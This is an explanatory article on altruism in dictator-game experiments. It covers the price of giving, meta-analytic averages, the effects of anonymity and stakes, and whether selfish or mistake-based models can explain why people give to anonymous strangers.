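# Altruism in Game Theory: Dictator-Game Giving, the Price of Giving, and the Limits of Selfish Models

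## What is the dictator game, and what would a selfish player do in it?

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to another person, the recipient. The recipient must accept whatever the dictator passes, which may be nothing. Economists have used the game since the 1980s to study altruism, which *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) defines as a sacrifice that benefits others. The dictator game is part of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what several people choose, but it is hardly a game in that sense because only the dictator makes a choice.

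*Which Is the Fair Sex?* (Andreoni and Vesterlund, 2001) describes a typical session. Economics students sat in a large lecture hall, and each received an envelope with instructions, a pencil and a numbered claim check. On a form, each student divided tokens between themselves and another student in the room. The tokens converted into points worth 10 cents each. The experimenters shuffled the forms, paired them at random, and used a random-number table to pick which decision to carry out. The students then exchanged their claim checks for envelopes of cash. Nobody, including the experimenters, could match a name to a decision.

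Each of these precautions removes a selfish reason for giving. If the same two people met repeatedly, a dictator might give in the hope that the other person would return the gift next time, so the experimenters carry out only one decision with one partner. If the recipient knew who the dictator was, a gift might earn the dictator a good reputation or prevent an awkward conversation afterwards, so the partners never learn each other's identity. If the recipient could refuse the division, a dictator might give to avoid a refusal, so the recipient has no power to refuse. Andreoni and Vesterlund's students also received money from another student's decision, but not from the student they had given to, so no student could be repaying a favour or earning one.

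### Where the game came from

The dictator game is a simplified version of the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze brought into the laboratory in a 1982 paper. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get the shares the proposer suggested. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players care only about their own money, the responder accepts any positive offer, because a little is better than nothing. The proposer expects this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

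Real players don't play the ultimatum game this way. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, put the average offer at around 40 to 50 percent of the money, and report that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 percent. The refusals are hard to square with selfishness, because a responder who refuses gives up money. The offers are more ambiguous, because responders turn down small amounts so often that a proposer makes the most money by offering about 40 percent or an even half. A proposer who cares only about money, and has a fair idea of what responders will accept, therefore makes much the same offer as a kind one.

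Taking away the responder's veto shows whether people share only because they fear rejection. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) did this in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* with 161 psychology undergraduates at Cornell University. Each student chose between two ways of dividing $20 with an anonymous classmate: $18 for themselves and $2 for the other, or $10 each. The classmate could not reject either division, so fear of rejection could not explain why about three-quarters of the students chose the even split.

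List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, identifies this as the first dictator game in economics but calls the choice hypothetical, which is not quite right. Kahneman and colleagues told the class that they would draw eight pairs at random and pay them according to their answers, though each student's answer had only a small chance of affecting real payments. Students also had only two options, and even the greedier one gave the classmate $2, so nobody could keep everything or choose an amount in between.

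Later researchers copied the version in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994), by Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, which let dictators divide the money much more freely. The study ran both the ultimatum and the dictator game with and without real pay. With real pay, the divisions differed significantly between the two games, so Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain people's behavior. Some of what looks like kindness in an ultimatum game is presumably caution about having an offer rejected.

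One-sided division is older than the ultimatum game, though. Güth recalls that one inspiration for the ultimatum experiment was the fair outcomes psychologists had seen in 1970s reward-allocation studies, where one participant divides a reward. He wondered whether the fairness would survive if the other person could respond. Economists later arrived at one-sided division by removing that response from the ultimatum game.

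### What a player gets and what a player wants

Predicting what a selfish dictator would do requires distinguishing payoff from utility. A payoff is the money a player receives. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by the player's preferences, which need not depend on the player's own money.

Take a Cornell student who chose $10 each over $18 and $2. Her payoff was $8 lower than it could have been. Her utility was not lower, because she preferred the outcome she picked, and the higher number goes to whatever she prefers. The size of the numbers means nothing here, only their order. One can write 2 for the even split and 1 for the uneven one, or 700 and 3, and the description of her is the same. (Game theorists often use "payoff" for the utility numbers too, which does not help.)

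Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, distinguishes a game protocol from a game. The protocol is what the experimenter sets, namely the rules and the money that each way of playing will bring. A game also includes the players' own preferences over the different ways of playing, which need not follow the money. Someone might refuse stolen cash but gladly take the same sum from an honest source. In Weibull's view, experimenters had been careful about the protocol but had mostly guessed at the preferences.

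The purely selfish model assumes that a player's utility equals that player's own payoff, regardless of how much money anyone else gets.

### What it costs to give

In the simplest dictator game a dollar that the dictator gives up is a dollar that the recipient gets. The experimenter can change this rate. One of Andreoni and Vesterlund's decisions gave the dictator 40 tokens, worth 1 point each if the dictator held them and 3 points each if the dictator passed them. At 10 cents a point, the choices look like this:

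| Tokens passed | Dictator's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $0.00 | 0% |
| 10 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 25% |
| 20 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 50% |
| 40 | $0.00 | $12.00 | 100% |

The giving multiplier, m, is the money the recipient gets for each unit the dictator gives up, which here is 3. The price of giving, p, is what it costs the dictator to give the recipient one unit. It equals 1/m, or about 33 cents for each dollar the recipient gets. (Andreoni and Vesterlund use m for the dictator's income.) The sacrifice is the share of the endowment that the dictator gives up.

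A dictator in this position in effect has $4 to spend on herself and the recipient. Each dollar she keeps costs her $1, and each dollar the recipient gets costs her a third of a dollar. In every row of the table, her own payoff plus one-third of the recipient's payoff therefore equals $4.

If the values are reversed, so that each of the 40 tokens is worth 3 points held and 1 point passed, the multiplier is one-third and the price is 3. The dictator now gives up $3 for every $1 the stranger gets. To split the money equally, she has to pass 30 tokens, three-quarters of what she has, compared with 10 tokens, or a quarter, in the table. Each player ends up with $3 in both cases.

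The dictator's sacrifice therefore needs to be measured separately from the recipient's payoff. Suppose the same dictator, still aiming at equal payoffs, has 40 tokens worth 1 point each to either person. She passes 20, which costs her half her money and gives the stranger $2. When the multiplier rises to 3, she passes only 10, and the stranger gets $3. The stranger gets more although the dictator gives up less, so whether she has become more generous depends on which amount is measured. A claim that people "give more" when giving is cheap can be true of the money received and false of the money given up, so it should specify which it describes.

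Prices like these also exist outside the laboratory. Tax deductions for donations lower the price of giving. A donor who saves 30 cents of tax on every dollar donated pays 70 cents for each dollar the charity receives. An employer that matches its staff's donations one for one cuts the price in half.

### What a selfish dictator does

Suppose a dictator starts with 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her, and can pass x of them to a recipient, for whom each is worth m points. If she is purely selfish, she passes nothing, whatever the value of m.

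Her payoff is 40 − x, and the recipient's payoff is m × x.

A selfish player's utility is her own payoff, U = 40 − x, where x is the number of tokens she passes. Each token she passes lowers her utility by 1, so her best choice is x = 0.

The multiplier m affects the recipient's payoff but not the selfish player's utility. Even if m were 100, so that passing one 10-cent token gave the recipient $10, the selfish player would keep the token. She would be willing to pass tokens only if holding them were worth nothing to her, and then she would be indifferent between keeping and passing them.

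The selfish model predicts that the dictator gives nothing and that she still gives nothing when the price of giving changes. An experiment at a single price can test only the first prediction. To test the second, the experimenter has to vary the price.

The argument also rests on unusually few assumptions. Weibull lists those needed to predict that a proposer in a small ultimatum game will offer 10 percent and the responder will accept. The responder must prefer a little money to none and act on that preference. The proposer must know both of these things about the responder, prefer 90 percent to 50, and act on that preference. If the prediction fails, any of these five assumptions may be wrong, including the one about what the proposer knows. The dictator game has no responder, so the argument assumes only that the dictator prefers more money for herself and acts on that preference. If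 she gives money away, at least one of those two assumptions is false.

### Selfish and rational are different claims

A person can give money away and still be rational, though economists had long treated rationality and selfishness as the same thing. Rationality, in the sense economists need, means making consistent choices. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) counts choices as rational if one well-behaved ranking of outcomes could have produced them. Selfishness is a claim about that ranking, namely that it depends only on one's own money.

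Deliberate giving contradicts selfishness but not rational choice, because a preference for giving can be consistent. A dictator who splits every sum evenly is not selfish, but her preferences are consistent. If a dictator takes $18 over an even split and ten minutes later takes the even split over $18, with nothing else changed, her choices are inconsistent unless she likes the two options equally, even though one of those choices was greedy.

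List gives a plausible account of how game theory got mixed up with selfishness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, developed both a theory of how to play and a theory of utility, and their axioms for utility place no restriction on whether a person cares about other people's income. Game theorists then put most of their effort into the theory of play. Experimenters who wanted to test it needed utility numbers, so they used the subjects' own monetary payoffs. Their experiments therefore tested equilibrium play and selfish preferences together, and a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. Güth and Kocher similarly argue that the results of their own game reject what they call material opportunism, the idea that people maximise their own payoff in every situation, but need not reject rationality in a broader sense.

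The claim that people choose rationally can be tested even if utility can include anything. Any single gift would count as rational, so the test needs several choices by the same person at different prices. Some combinations of those choices fit no stable preference ranking. Andreoni and Miller checked their subjects' choices for such inconsistencies, and nearly all of the subjects were consistent, but a few were not.

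The other objection is that the givers may have made a mistake. The selfish choice in a dictator game is to pass zero tokens, and nobody can pass fewer, so any slip by a selfish dictator looks like kindness. Andreoni and colleagues report the same worry about public-goods games, in which members of a group choose how much to pay into a shared account. The worry is weaker for dictator games, which are much easier to understand, but it is another reason to collect more than one decision from each person.

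How much the failure of the selfishness assumption matters to economics depends on why economists accepted it. Kahneman and colleagues describe a range of positions. The most cautious economists treat selfishness as a convenient assumption and will drop it only if something else predicts prices and quantities better. Others think markets are like poker, a setting in which people suspend their ordinary decency. At the far end is the view that any apparent concern for strangers is really strategic. The dictator game tests this last view most directly, because the dictator has no strategic reason to give. Giving in the game is much weaker evidence against the cautious position, which makes no claim about how people behave in classroom experiments.

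Later theorists mostly kept the assumption that players are consistent but dropped the assumption that they are selfish. Gintis (2005) describes the newer models as based on rational decision theory, with players who care about their own money, other people's payoffs and how the game unfolds.

People pass money to strangers who will never know who they were, and it is not obvious why. The amount they pass also changes with the price of giving, whereas a purely selfish dictator would keep everything at any price. If people care about more than their own money, a better utility function has to fit both the gifts and the response to price, and be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong.

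## How much do people give when nothing can come back to them?

The simplest evidence on giving comes from games in which the price of giving is one, such as the game Forsythe and colleagues ran. Dictators sat in room A and recipients in room B. Each pair played once, and neither player knew who the other was. The instructions described $5 as "provisionally allocated" to the pair and let the person in room A propose how to divide it. Everyone also received a show-up fee. The researchers ran sessions in April and September, some with real money and some without, and then added a paid $10 game.

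In the $10 game, 79 percent of dictators gave something and 20 percent gave exactly half (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998, *Dictator game giving*). The most common gift was $3. The purely selfish model therefore correctly predicted the behavior of about one dictator in five. Gifts were distributed similarly in the April and September sessions, and doubling the money did not detectably change the share that dictators gave.

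### What the recipient's veto adds

The paid sessions of Forsythe and colleagues suggest that fairness accounts for only part of an ultimatum offer and that proposers add the rest to avoid a refusal. Across many experiments, ultimatum proposers offer about 40 percent of the money on average, while dictators give about 28 percent. Fear of refusal thus seems to account for a little under a third of the typical ultimatum offer, though this split is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

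Fear of refusal cannot explain the remaining 28 percent, but dictators might still have had other selfish reasons to give, such as wanting to look decent to the experimenter. Some researchers therefore later ran double-blind sessions, in which the experimenter could not tell who gave what.

An early result from Bolton and Zwick seemed to contradict all this. In their "impunity game", a first player chose between an equal split of $4 and an unequal split in her own favour. The second player could reject the unequal split, but only the second player lost money by doing so, which put the first player nearly in a dictator's position. Over the last five of ten rounds, every first player took the unequal split every time, including in a round where it was $2.20 to $1.80 and being fair would have cost 20 cents.

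Bolton and colleagues ran a new experiment to find out why the two games differed so much. They found that dictators decide how much to give based on the money available in the whole session, rather than game by game. This fits the impunity results. The unequal splits in that experiment gave the second player between 20 cents and $1.80, and a first player who always chose them still left $5 of every $20 to the others, close to the share an ordinary dictator gives in a single game. Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators who spread a gift over several recipients made little effort to treat them equally. These dictators seem to have had a total in mind and to have cared less about which stranger got it.

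### The average and the people behind it

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), the standard summary of the evidence, is a meta-study, a statistical analysis that pools the results of many experiments. It pools 616 treatments (versions of an experiment, each with its own rules) from more than a hundred published experiments. On average, dictators gave 28.35 percent of the money.

Later work supports that figure. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) pooled 39 experiments on a variant in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator may take it. Most also ran an ordinary dictator game for comparison, in which dictators gave 27.5 percent. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust, except for the effect of letting dictators take money, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications.

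The average describes few actual dictators, however. Engel also reports how many people made each of the most distinctive choices, and those figures show where the average comes from:

| Gift | Share of dictators | Percentage points added to the average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.11% | 0 |
| Exactly half | 16.74% | 8.4 |
| Everything | 5.44% | 5.4 |
| Any other amount | 41.71% | 14.5 |

The last column combines the average and the shares as if they described exactly the same people, which is only approximately true. By this estimate, the roughly 22 percent of dictators who gave half or everything supplied nearly half of all the money given. Those who gave some other amount above zero gave about 35 percent on average. Among all who gave something, the average gift was about 44 percent.

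The distribution therefore has a tall peak at zero, a second peak at the equal split and a small one at giving everything. An average of 28 percent could also arise if everyone gave between 25 and 31 percent, but then no one would be purely selfish or insist on equality. A utility function fitted to the average would describe a mildly generous person, while more than a third of dictators give nothing, exactly as the purely selfish model predicts.

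Engel used two statistical models that treat gifts of zero differently. A Tobit model assumes that some people who gave nothing would have taken money from the recipient if the rules had allowed it, so their gifts pile up at zero. A hurdle model assumes that each dictator first decides whether to give and then, separately, how much. In the hurdle model, a change in the experiment could persuade more people to give without making existing givers more generous, or the reverse, and the average gift alone does not show which happened.

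Results also vary widely between treatments. In the $10 game of Forsythe and colleagues, 21 percent of dictators gave nothing, compared with two-thirds in the first double-blind experiment with the same sum. Among the Cornell students of Kahneman and colleagues, who had only two options, about three-quarters gave half. A figure like 28 percent is an average that depends on the designs experimenters happened to use.

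### What moves the amount

An experimenter who wants to test one thing has to fix everything else, and different teams fix things differently. One team uses students and $10, while another uses villagers and a day's wage. Engel's method uses these differences in a regression over all the treatments, which can estimate how much each feature matters while holding the others constant. Its weakness is that features tend to occur together. If most experiments in poor countries also recruit people who are not students, the regression has little data to separate the two influences. Later meta-analyses mostly study one or two features at a time, and some use only experiments that varied the feature on purpose.

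Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 18 dictator-game and 13 ultimatum-game comparisons of low and high stakes, all with real pay. In dictator games, people gave a larger share at low stakes than at high ones. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.145 (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.269). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's gifts vary. In ultimatum games the effect was almost zero, perhaps because proposers with more at stake are also more afraid of a refusal. The difference between the two games was not statistically significant.

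The stake effect of 0.145 is small, about 4 or 5 percentage points of the pie. This conversion uses a standard deviation of around 31 points. I inferred that figure from Flage's data, in which a difference of 8 percentage points between two averages corresponds to d = 0.26.

The stakes in these experiments usually did not differ much, though. In the median dictator study, the high stake was $20, 4.5 times the low one. Larney and colleagues found a larger effect where the stakes were further apart, and their fitted line predicts an effect of about d = 0.44 for a hundredfold difference. For a doubling, it predicts an effect close to zero, so it is not surprising that Forsythe and colleagues, with only 69 dictators, saw no change between $5 and $10. The evidence for the trend is weaker, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test and by far the largest effect comes from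 one small experiment in Bangladesh, which compared one day's wage with a hundred days' wages.

A later experiment, *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, used much larger sums. People decided how much to donate out of €5, €100 or €1,000:

| Money available | Average donation | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | €2.40 | 48% |
| €100 | €26.19 | 26% |
| €1,000 | €219.88 | 22% |

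The share donated fell by more than half, and nearly all of the fall came between €5 and €100. The amount donated rose about ninetyfold, so the share sacrificed and the money received again moved in opposite directions. The study compares these donations with Engel's data on deserving recipients, so the 48 percent given at €5 is not comparable to the 28 percent that dictators give in general. Raising the stake tenfold from €100 to €1,000 cut the share by only about 4 percentage points, which is reassuring for judging laboratory results.

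In most dictator games, the dictator has done nothing to earn the money. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues suspected that describing it as "provisionally allocated" also suggested that it belonged to both players. In two of their treatments, which Bolton and colleagues describe, they presented the $10 game as a sale, with the dictator as a seller whose price the buyer had to accept. One treatment chose the sellers at random, and the other gave the role to the people who scored highest on a current-events quiz. The sale wording alone had little effect, since the randomly chosen sellers gave about as much as the dictators of Forsythe and colleagues, but the quiz winners gave less.

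Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) also found, in a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments titled *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, that people give more out of unearned money. This result is hard to reconcile with simple models of altruism as well as with selfishness. A purely selfish dictator would keep the money wherever it came from, and a dictator who cared only about how much each player ended up with would give the same amount whether or not the money was earned. The result also means that the 28 percent average probably overstates what people would give a stranger out of their wages.

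The meta-analysis by Umer and colleagues also found larger gifts when the recipient was a charity. Flage found that in taking games, people took less from a charity than from an ordinary recipient, and less from recipients who had earned their money. The anonymous stranger in the standard game is usually another student in the same session, who is probably about as well off as the dictator. Someone might reasonably keep $10 rather than give it to such a person, yet still give $10 to a food bank, so low giving in the standard game doesn't necessarily mean that the dictator is ungenerous to people in need.

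**Real or imaginary money.** Forsythe and colleagues found that the distribution of dictators' gifts differed between paid and unpaid sessions, and they could replicate their ultimatum results only when they paid the players. Later experiments with hypothetical stakes have given mixed results, so Larney and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Flage found that people in taking games left more for the recipient when the payoffs were hypothetical, as one would expect when generosity costs them nothing. This is one of the less settled influences on giving, but the safest course is to rely on experiments that pay.

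The early experiments relied on university students. In Flage's taking games, non-students left more for the recipient than students did, so student samples may understate what the wider public would give. Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović (2022), in *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*, analysed 136 experimental conditions and found that women gave significantly more than men on average. The difference reversed when the recipient was a close friend or relative, and it also reversed in South Africa. These reversals suggest that the gap is more a response to circumstances than a fixed trait of either sex.

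Engel found that dictators in less developed countries gave more. In small-scale societies, Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people whose communities were more involved in markets made larger offers in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Engel sorted whole countries into broad categories, while Henrich and colleagues compared small communities, most of which would fall at the poorer end of Engel's scale.

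*Social preferences across different populations* (2017) compared dictator and ultimatum games across countries. It combined 144 dictator-game results with 96 ultimatum-game results, covering about 30 countries for each game, and included only standard designs in which anonymous players divided real money they had not earned. It measured development separately by an index of income, human development and poverty, by how easy it is to do business, and by the share of people with a bank account. On each measure, the less developed the country, the weaker the evidence that dictators give less than ultimatum proposers offer. In the poorest countries, the analysis could not reject the hypothesis that the two amounts are equal.

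If that is right, Forsythe and colleagues' conclusion that fairness alone cannot explain ultimatum offers may hold mainly in rich countries, where researchers had mostly tested it. But failing to find a difference does not show that the difference is zero, and a real difference is easier to miss where there are fewer experiments. The interpretation also assumes that proposers everywhere are equally good at judging what responders will accept and equally willing to risk a refusal.

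### Selfish players who make mistakes

A selfish dictator could make any single gift by mistake, but a model of such mistakes also makes predictions about the distribution of gifts that we can test against Engel's figures.

Suppose a dictator has $10 and can give any whole number of dollars. In the crudest version of the model, some dictators keep everything and the rest pick one of the eleven amounts at random. If the model is set to match the 36 percent who give nothing, the other 64 percent are split evenly, with 6.4 percent giving each of the other ten amounts.

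A more sensible version makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Economists often write this as a probability of giving x dollars that is proportional to e^(−λx), where λ is a number that measures how strongly the cost deters the dictator. If λ is zero, the dictator chooses at random, and if λ is very large, she never gives anything. Setting λ so that 36 percent give nothing fixes all the other predictions too:

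| | Engel's data | Random mistakes | Costly mistakes are rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 36.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Give exactly half | 16.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Give everything | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Average gift | 28% | 35% | 17% |

Neither version produces a peak at the equal split. In the second, the share of dictators falls with every additional dollar given, so fewer people should give $5 than $4. The real share giving half is more than four times what this version predicts. Random mistakes would produce roughly the observed share who give everything, so some of those people may have been confused. The calculation is simplified, since the experiments Engel pooled used many different sums and rules, but no reasonable change to the sum would create a peak in the middle.

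A confused person might pick half because it is an obvious number. That would explain the peak, but not the other patterns. Dictators give more to a charity than to a fellow student and less when they have earned the money, and there is no obvious reason why the recipient or the source of the money should change how often people make mistakes. The impunity game is further evidence against confusion. Over the last five rounds, ten first players made 50 choices and never chose the fair split by accident, although the task was very similar and a mistake could cost as little as 20 cents. Unlike one-shot dictators, they had already had five rounds of practice, but a choice between keeping and giving hardly needs more.

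If mistakes depend on what they cost in euros, a selfish person should be just as reluctant to lose €50 by accident whether she has €100 or €1,000. A model with this assumption, set to reproduce the large-stakes experiment's average gift of €26 at €100, predicts an average of about €30 at €1,000. The actual average was €220. The model could fit better if it assumed that dictators judge a mistake by its share of the pie instead of its cost in euros, but then a dictator who gives away €220 is no longer acting as if she cared about how much money she ends up with.

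## Could the giving be self-interest in disguise?

A defender of the selfish model can explain the gifts without calling them mistakes. The dictator may gain something the experimenter forgot to count, such as an invitation to the next paid session. Or she may be following a habit or instinct that benefits her in ordinary life but not in the laboratory. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them separately.

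### Is the experimenter the audience?

In the games run by Forsythe and colleagues, the experimenters knew who gave what. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991), the working paper behind a 1994 article, explains why this might matter. Dictators might fear that they won't be invited to later experiments if they seem greedy, or they might not want the experimenter to think badly of them. If such worries explain all the giving, dictators whom nobody can identify should give nothing.

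To test this, Hoffman and colleagues designed the double-blind procedure:

1. Fifteen students go to room A and fourteen to room B. Each gets $5 for turning up, and one student in room A earns another $10 as the monitor.
2. The monitor calls the other fourteen students in room A one at a time and hands each an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes hold ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. Two hold twenty blank slips and no money.
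3. The student opens the envelope inside a large cardboard box, which hides her hands. She leaves ten items in the envelope, in any mix of bills and slips, and pockets the rest, so every envelope feels equally thick.
4. She seals the envelope, drops it in a box with the others and leaves.
5. The monitor takes the box to room B, opens one envelope for each recipient, writes down the contents without a name and hands them over.

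If all fourteen dictators had money and every envelope came back with only paper in it, the experimenter would know that each of them had kept everything. Because two of the envelopes start with no money, a dictator who leaves only paper might never have had any.

Giving fell sharply, with about two-thirds of the 36 dictators leaving nothing and 84 percent leaving either nothing or $1. Two gave half and one gave $9. The average gift was 92 cents, and those three people gave about $19 of the roughly $33 total. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games depends mostly on what other people might know or think, and very little on a private taste for fairness.

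Even if dictators give to win the experimenter's good opinion, the purely selfish model would still fail to explain their giving, because a dictator who pays $3 for that good opinion cares about something besides her own payoff. Giving in the hope of an invitation to the next session would fit the model, since that motive is about money.

It also leaves the remaining third of dictators unexplained. They might still have worried about what the recipient would think, since anyone who opened a nearly empty envelope would know that somebody had been greedy. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, removed this worry too. They copied the double-blind procedure with ten £1 coins and ten metal discs in place of bills and paper, and picked the recipients at random from British phone directories. The monitor and an experimenter then posted the envelopes. Some recipients got the instructions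 along with the money, so they could judge how kind the dictator had been. Others got only the money, with no hint that it came from an experiment.

| Experiment | Who can learn of the decision | Gave nothing | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues, $10 | Experimenter knows who gave what | 21% | 23% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, $10 | Recipient sees an anonymous gift | 64% | 9.2% |
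| Koch and Normann, £10, informed recipients | Recipient sees an anonymous gift | 58% | 10.3% |
| Koch and Normann, £10, uninformed recipients | Recipient does not know there was a decision | 64% | 9.4% |

Keeping the recipients uninformed made almost no difference to giving. With 36 dictators in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* (Winking, 2014) reports a similar result. That study varied whether recipients would learn of every decision, no decisions, only decisions to give nothing, or only decisions to give something. Selfish dictators felt more shame when the recipient would find out, but they hardly changed what they gave.

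About a third of dictators still give when nobody can blame or thank them, and in Koch and Normann's experiment those who gave handed over about a quarter of the money. Eckel and Grossman (1996) found small gifts between anonymous students in a double-blind game, and much larger ones when the recipient was the American Red Cross.

### How much does anonymity really change?

The 23 percent and 9 percent figures come from different laboratories, and Hoffman and colleagues changed more than what the experimenter knew. Their dictators handled real bills behind a cardboard box, under instructions that emphasized secrecy. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) tried to separate these features by weakening anonymity one step at a time. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes the experiment. One version dropped the monitor and the envelopes without money.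 The next let the experimenters open each envelope and see whose it was. In the last, dictators filled in a form and collected their cash from the experimenter in person. Giving rose as anonymity weakened, as predicted, but the differences between most pairs of versions were not statistically significant.

Researchers who changed only the anonymity have mostly found smaller effects. Bolton and colleagues ran a direct test and found no effect of being observed by the experimenter. They attributed the differences between earlier studies to the written instructions. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, made the same change in three common games and found no significant effect in any. *Gender and Generosity* reports that double-blind procedures did not change giving by men or women. Andreoni and Miller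 used numbered claim checks and had an assistant hand out the payments without knowing the amounts, yet their subjects gave 23 percent when the price of giving was one.

Franzen and Pointner's *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited* (2012), however, supports the self-interest explanation. The study used the randomized-response technique, which survey researchers developed for embarrassing questions. A chance device tells some people what to answer, so nobody can tell whether an answer was that person's own decision. Giving almost disappeared under this technique.

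Very strict anonymity may make the recipient less believable. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, estimate that double-blind procedures cut giving by about half, but they suggest that some dictators may suspect there is no recipient. Paying a second person for doing nothing would seem odd to a dictator, and one who doubted that the recipient existed would keep the money however much she cared about other people. In an experiment by Charness and Gneezy that Engelmann and Strobel discuss, revealing family names raised the average gift from 18 to 27 percent, possibly because a name is evidence that the recipient exists.

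Dictators gave least in Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002), where they earned their $10 or $40 in a quiz and then decided under double-blind conditions. Between 92 and 97 percent gave nothing, and nobody gave more than a fifth of the money, which is about as close to the selfish prediction as dictator games get. But anonymity is only part of the reason, since earning the money also reduces giving when the experimenter can see the decision.

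I think being observed accounts for some of the giving in some designs, perhaps much of it where the instructions emphasize secrecy, but the effect is too inconsistent to explain the rest.

### Do people give because it is an experiment?

Giving may also be a response to the task itself. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a blog post, points out that a dictator who gives nothing has come to a laboratory, read some instructions and then done nothing before collecting the money. Some subjects may feel that the experimenter wants them to use the one option on offer. If this explains the giving, people who do not know they are in an experiment will keep windfalls.

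*Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013) describes such a test. A man posing as a traveller in a hurry gave casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas while another stranger stood nearby. None of the people who didn't know it was an experiment shared any chips.

The result is a reason not to treat 28 percent as the amount people give to strangers in the street. It is weaker evidence that people don't care about strangers, because offering someone casino chips in person is awkward in a way that filling in a form is not, and the stranger at the bus stop had no obvious claim on the money. The suspicion about the task also does little to explain why dictators give more to a charity than to a student, since they have the same option in both cases.

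### Habits from repeated life

Outside the laboratory, most people deal mainly with people they will meet again, and kindness to them often benefits the giver. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith argued in 1996 that subjects bring this experience to the laboratory, and that small changes in the wording of the instructions can make a one-off decision feel more or less like ordinary social life. In a 1999 comment, *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, Bohnet and Frey disputed that reciprocity explained the results. In their experiments, dictators could identify the recipients but recipients could not identify them, so no recipient could return a favour. The average gift rose to 52 percent of the money, and about 40 percent of dictators gave more than half.

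David Rand and colleagues developed the idea about habits into the social heuristics hypothesis. People learn rules of thumb that work in daily life, apply them first in unfamiliar situations, and correct them only if they stop to think. In a one-shot anonymous game, any correction should make them more selfish, because they gain nothing by being generous. The hypothesis predicts that people in a hurry will be more generous than people with time to reflect.

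Early results suggested that people give more when they decide quickly. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak had groups of four play a public-goods game, and subjects who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) coordinated a replication in 21 laboratories, but two-thirds of the hurried subjects missed the deadline, and the result depended on whether they were counted. When everyone was included, hurried subjects contributed 0.37 percentage points less than delayed ones, a negligible difference. When only those who obeyed the time limit were included, hurried subjects contributed about 10 points more.

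The second comparison is misleading because the people who obey the time limit are not a random sample. If people who find the instructions confusing are slow and also contribute little, dropping slow people removes many low contributors from the hurried group. The delayed group loses almost nobody, since anyone can wait ten seconds. The hurried group would then look more generous even if hurry changed nobody's decision.

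The evidence that intuition makes people more generous is no better for dictator games. A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand and colleagues found that promoting intuition made women, but not men, more generous. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 22 studies of altruism with more than 12,000 subjects and found an overall effect very close to zero. It also found little sign that opposite effects in different groups were cancelling out.

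Experience can shape generosity even if it doesn't work through snap judgements. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand had subjects play either long repeated games in which cooperation paid or short ones in which it did not. Subjects who had played the long games were more generous in the one-shot games that followed. I find this more convincing than the time-pressure studies, but it is evidence about where people learn to be generous. A subject who develops a taste for sharing in the first half of a session is not giving in the second half because they expect a return.

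### Meetings that only look one-shot

Evolutionary theorists make a version of the same argument, with natural selection in place of learning. Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, simulated agents who meet in pairs, some only once and others many times. Each agent gets an imperfect clue about which kind of pair it is in, then chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's by a larger amount. Agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants.

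An agent can mistake a one-shot meeting for a repeated one and cooperate once at a loss, or mistake a repeated meeting for a one-shot one and lose a whole relationship.

A simplified calculation shows how lopsided these are. Let cooperating cost 1 and bring the partner 3, let a repeated relationship last ten rounds, and suppose that the partner cooperates for as long as the agent does. Two cooperators each gain 2 a round, or 20 in all. An agent who defects takes 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Wrongly defecting therefore costs 17, while wrongly cooperating costs 1. If q is the probability that the meeting is a repeated one, cooperating is the better bet whenever

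17q > 1 − q, that is, q > 1/18.

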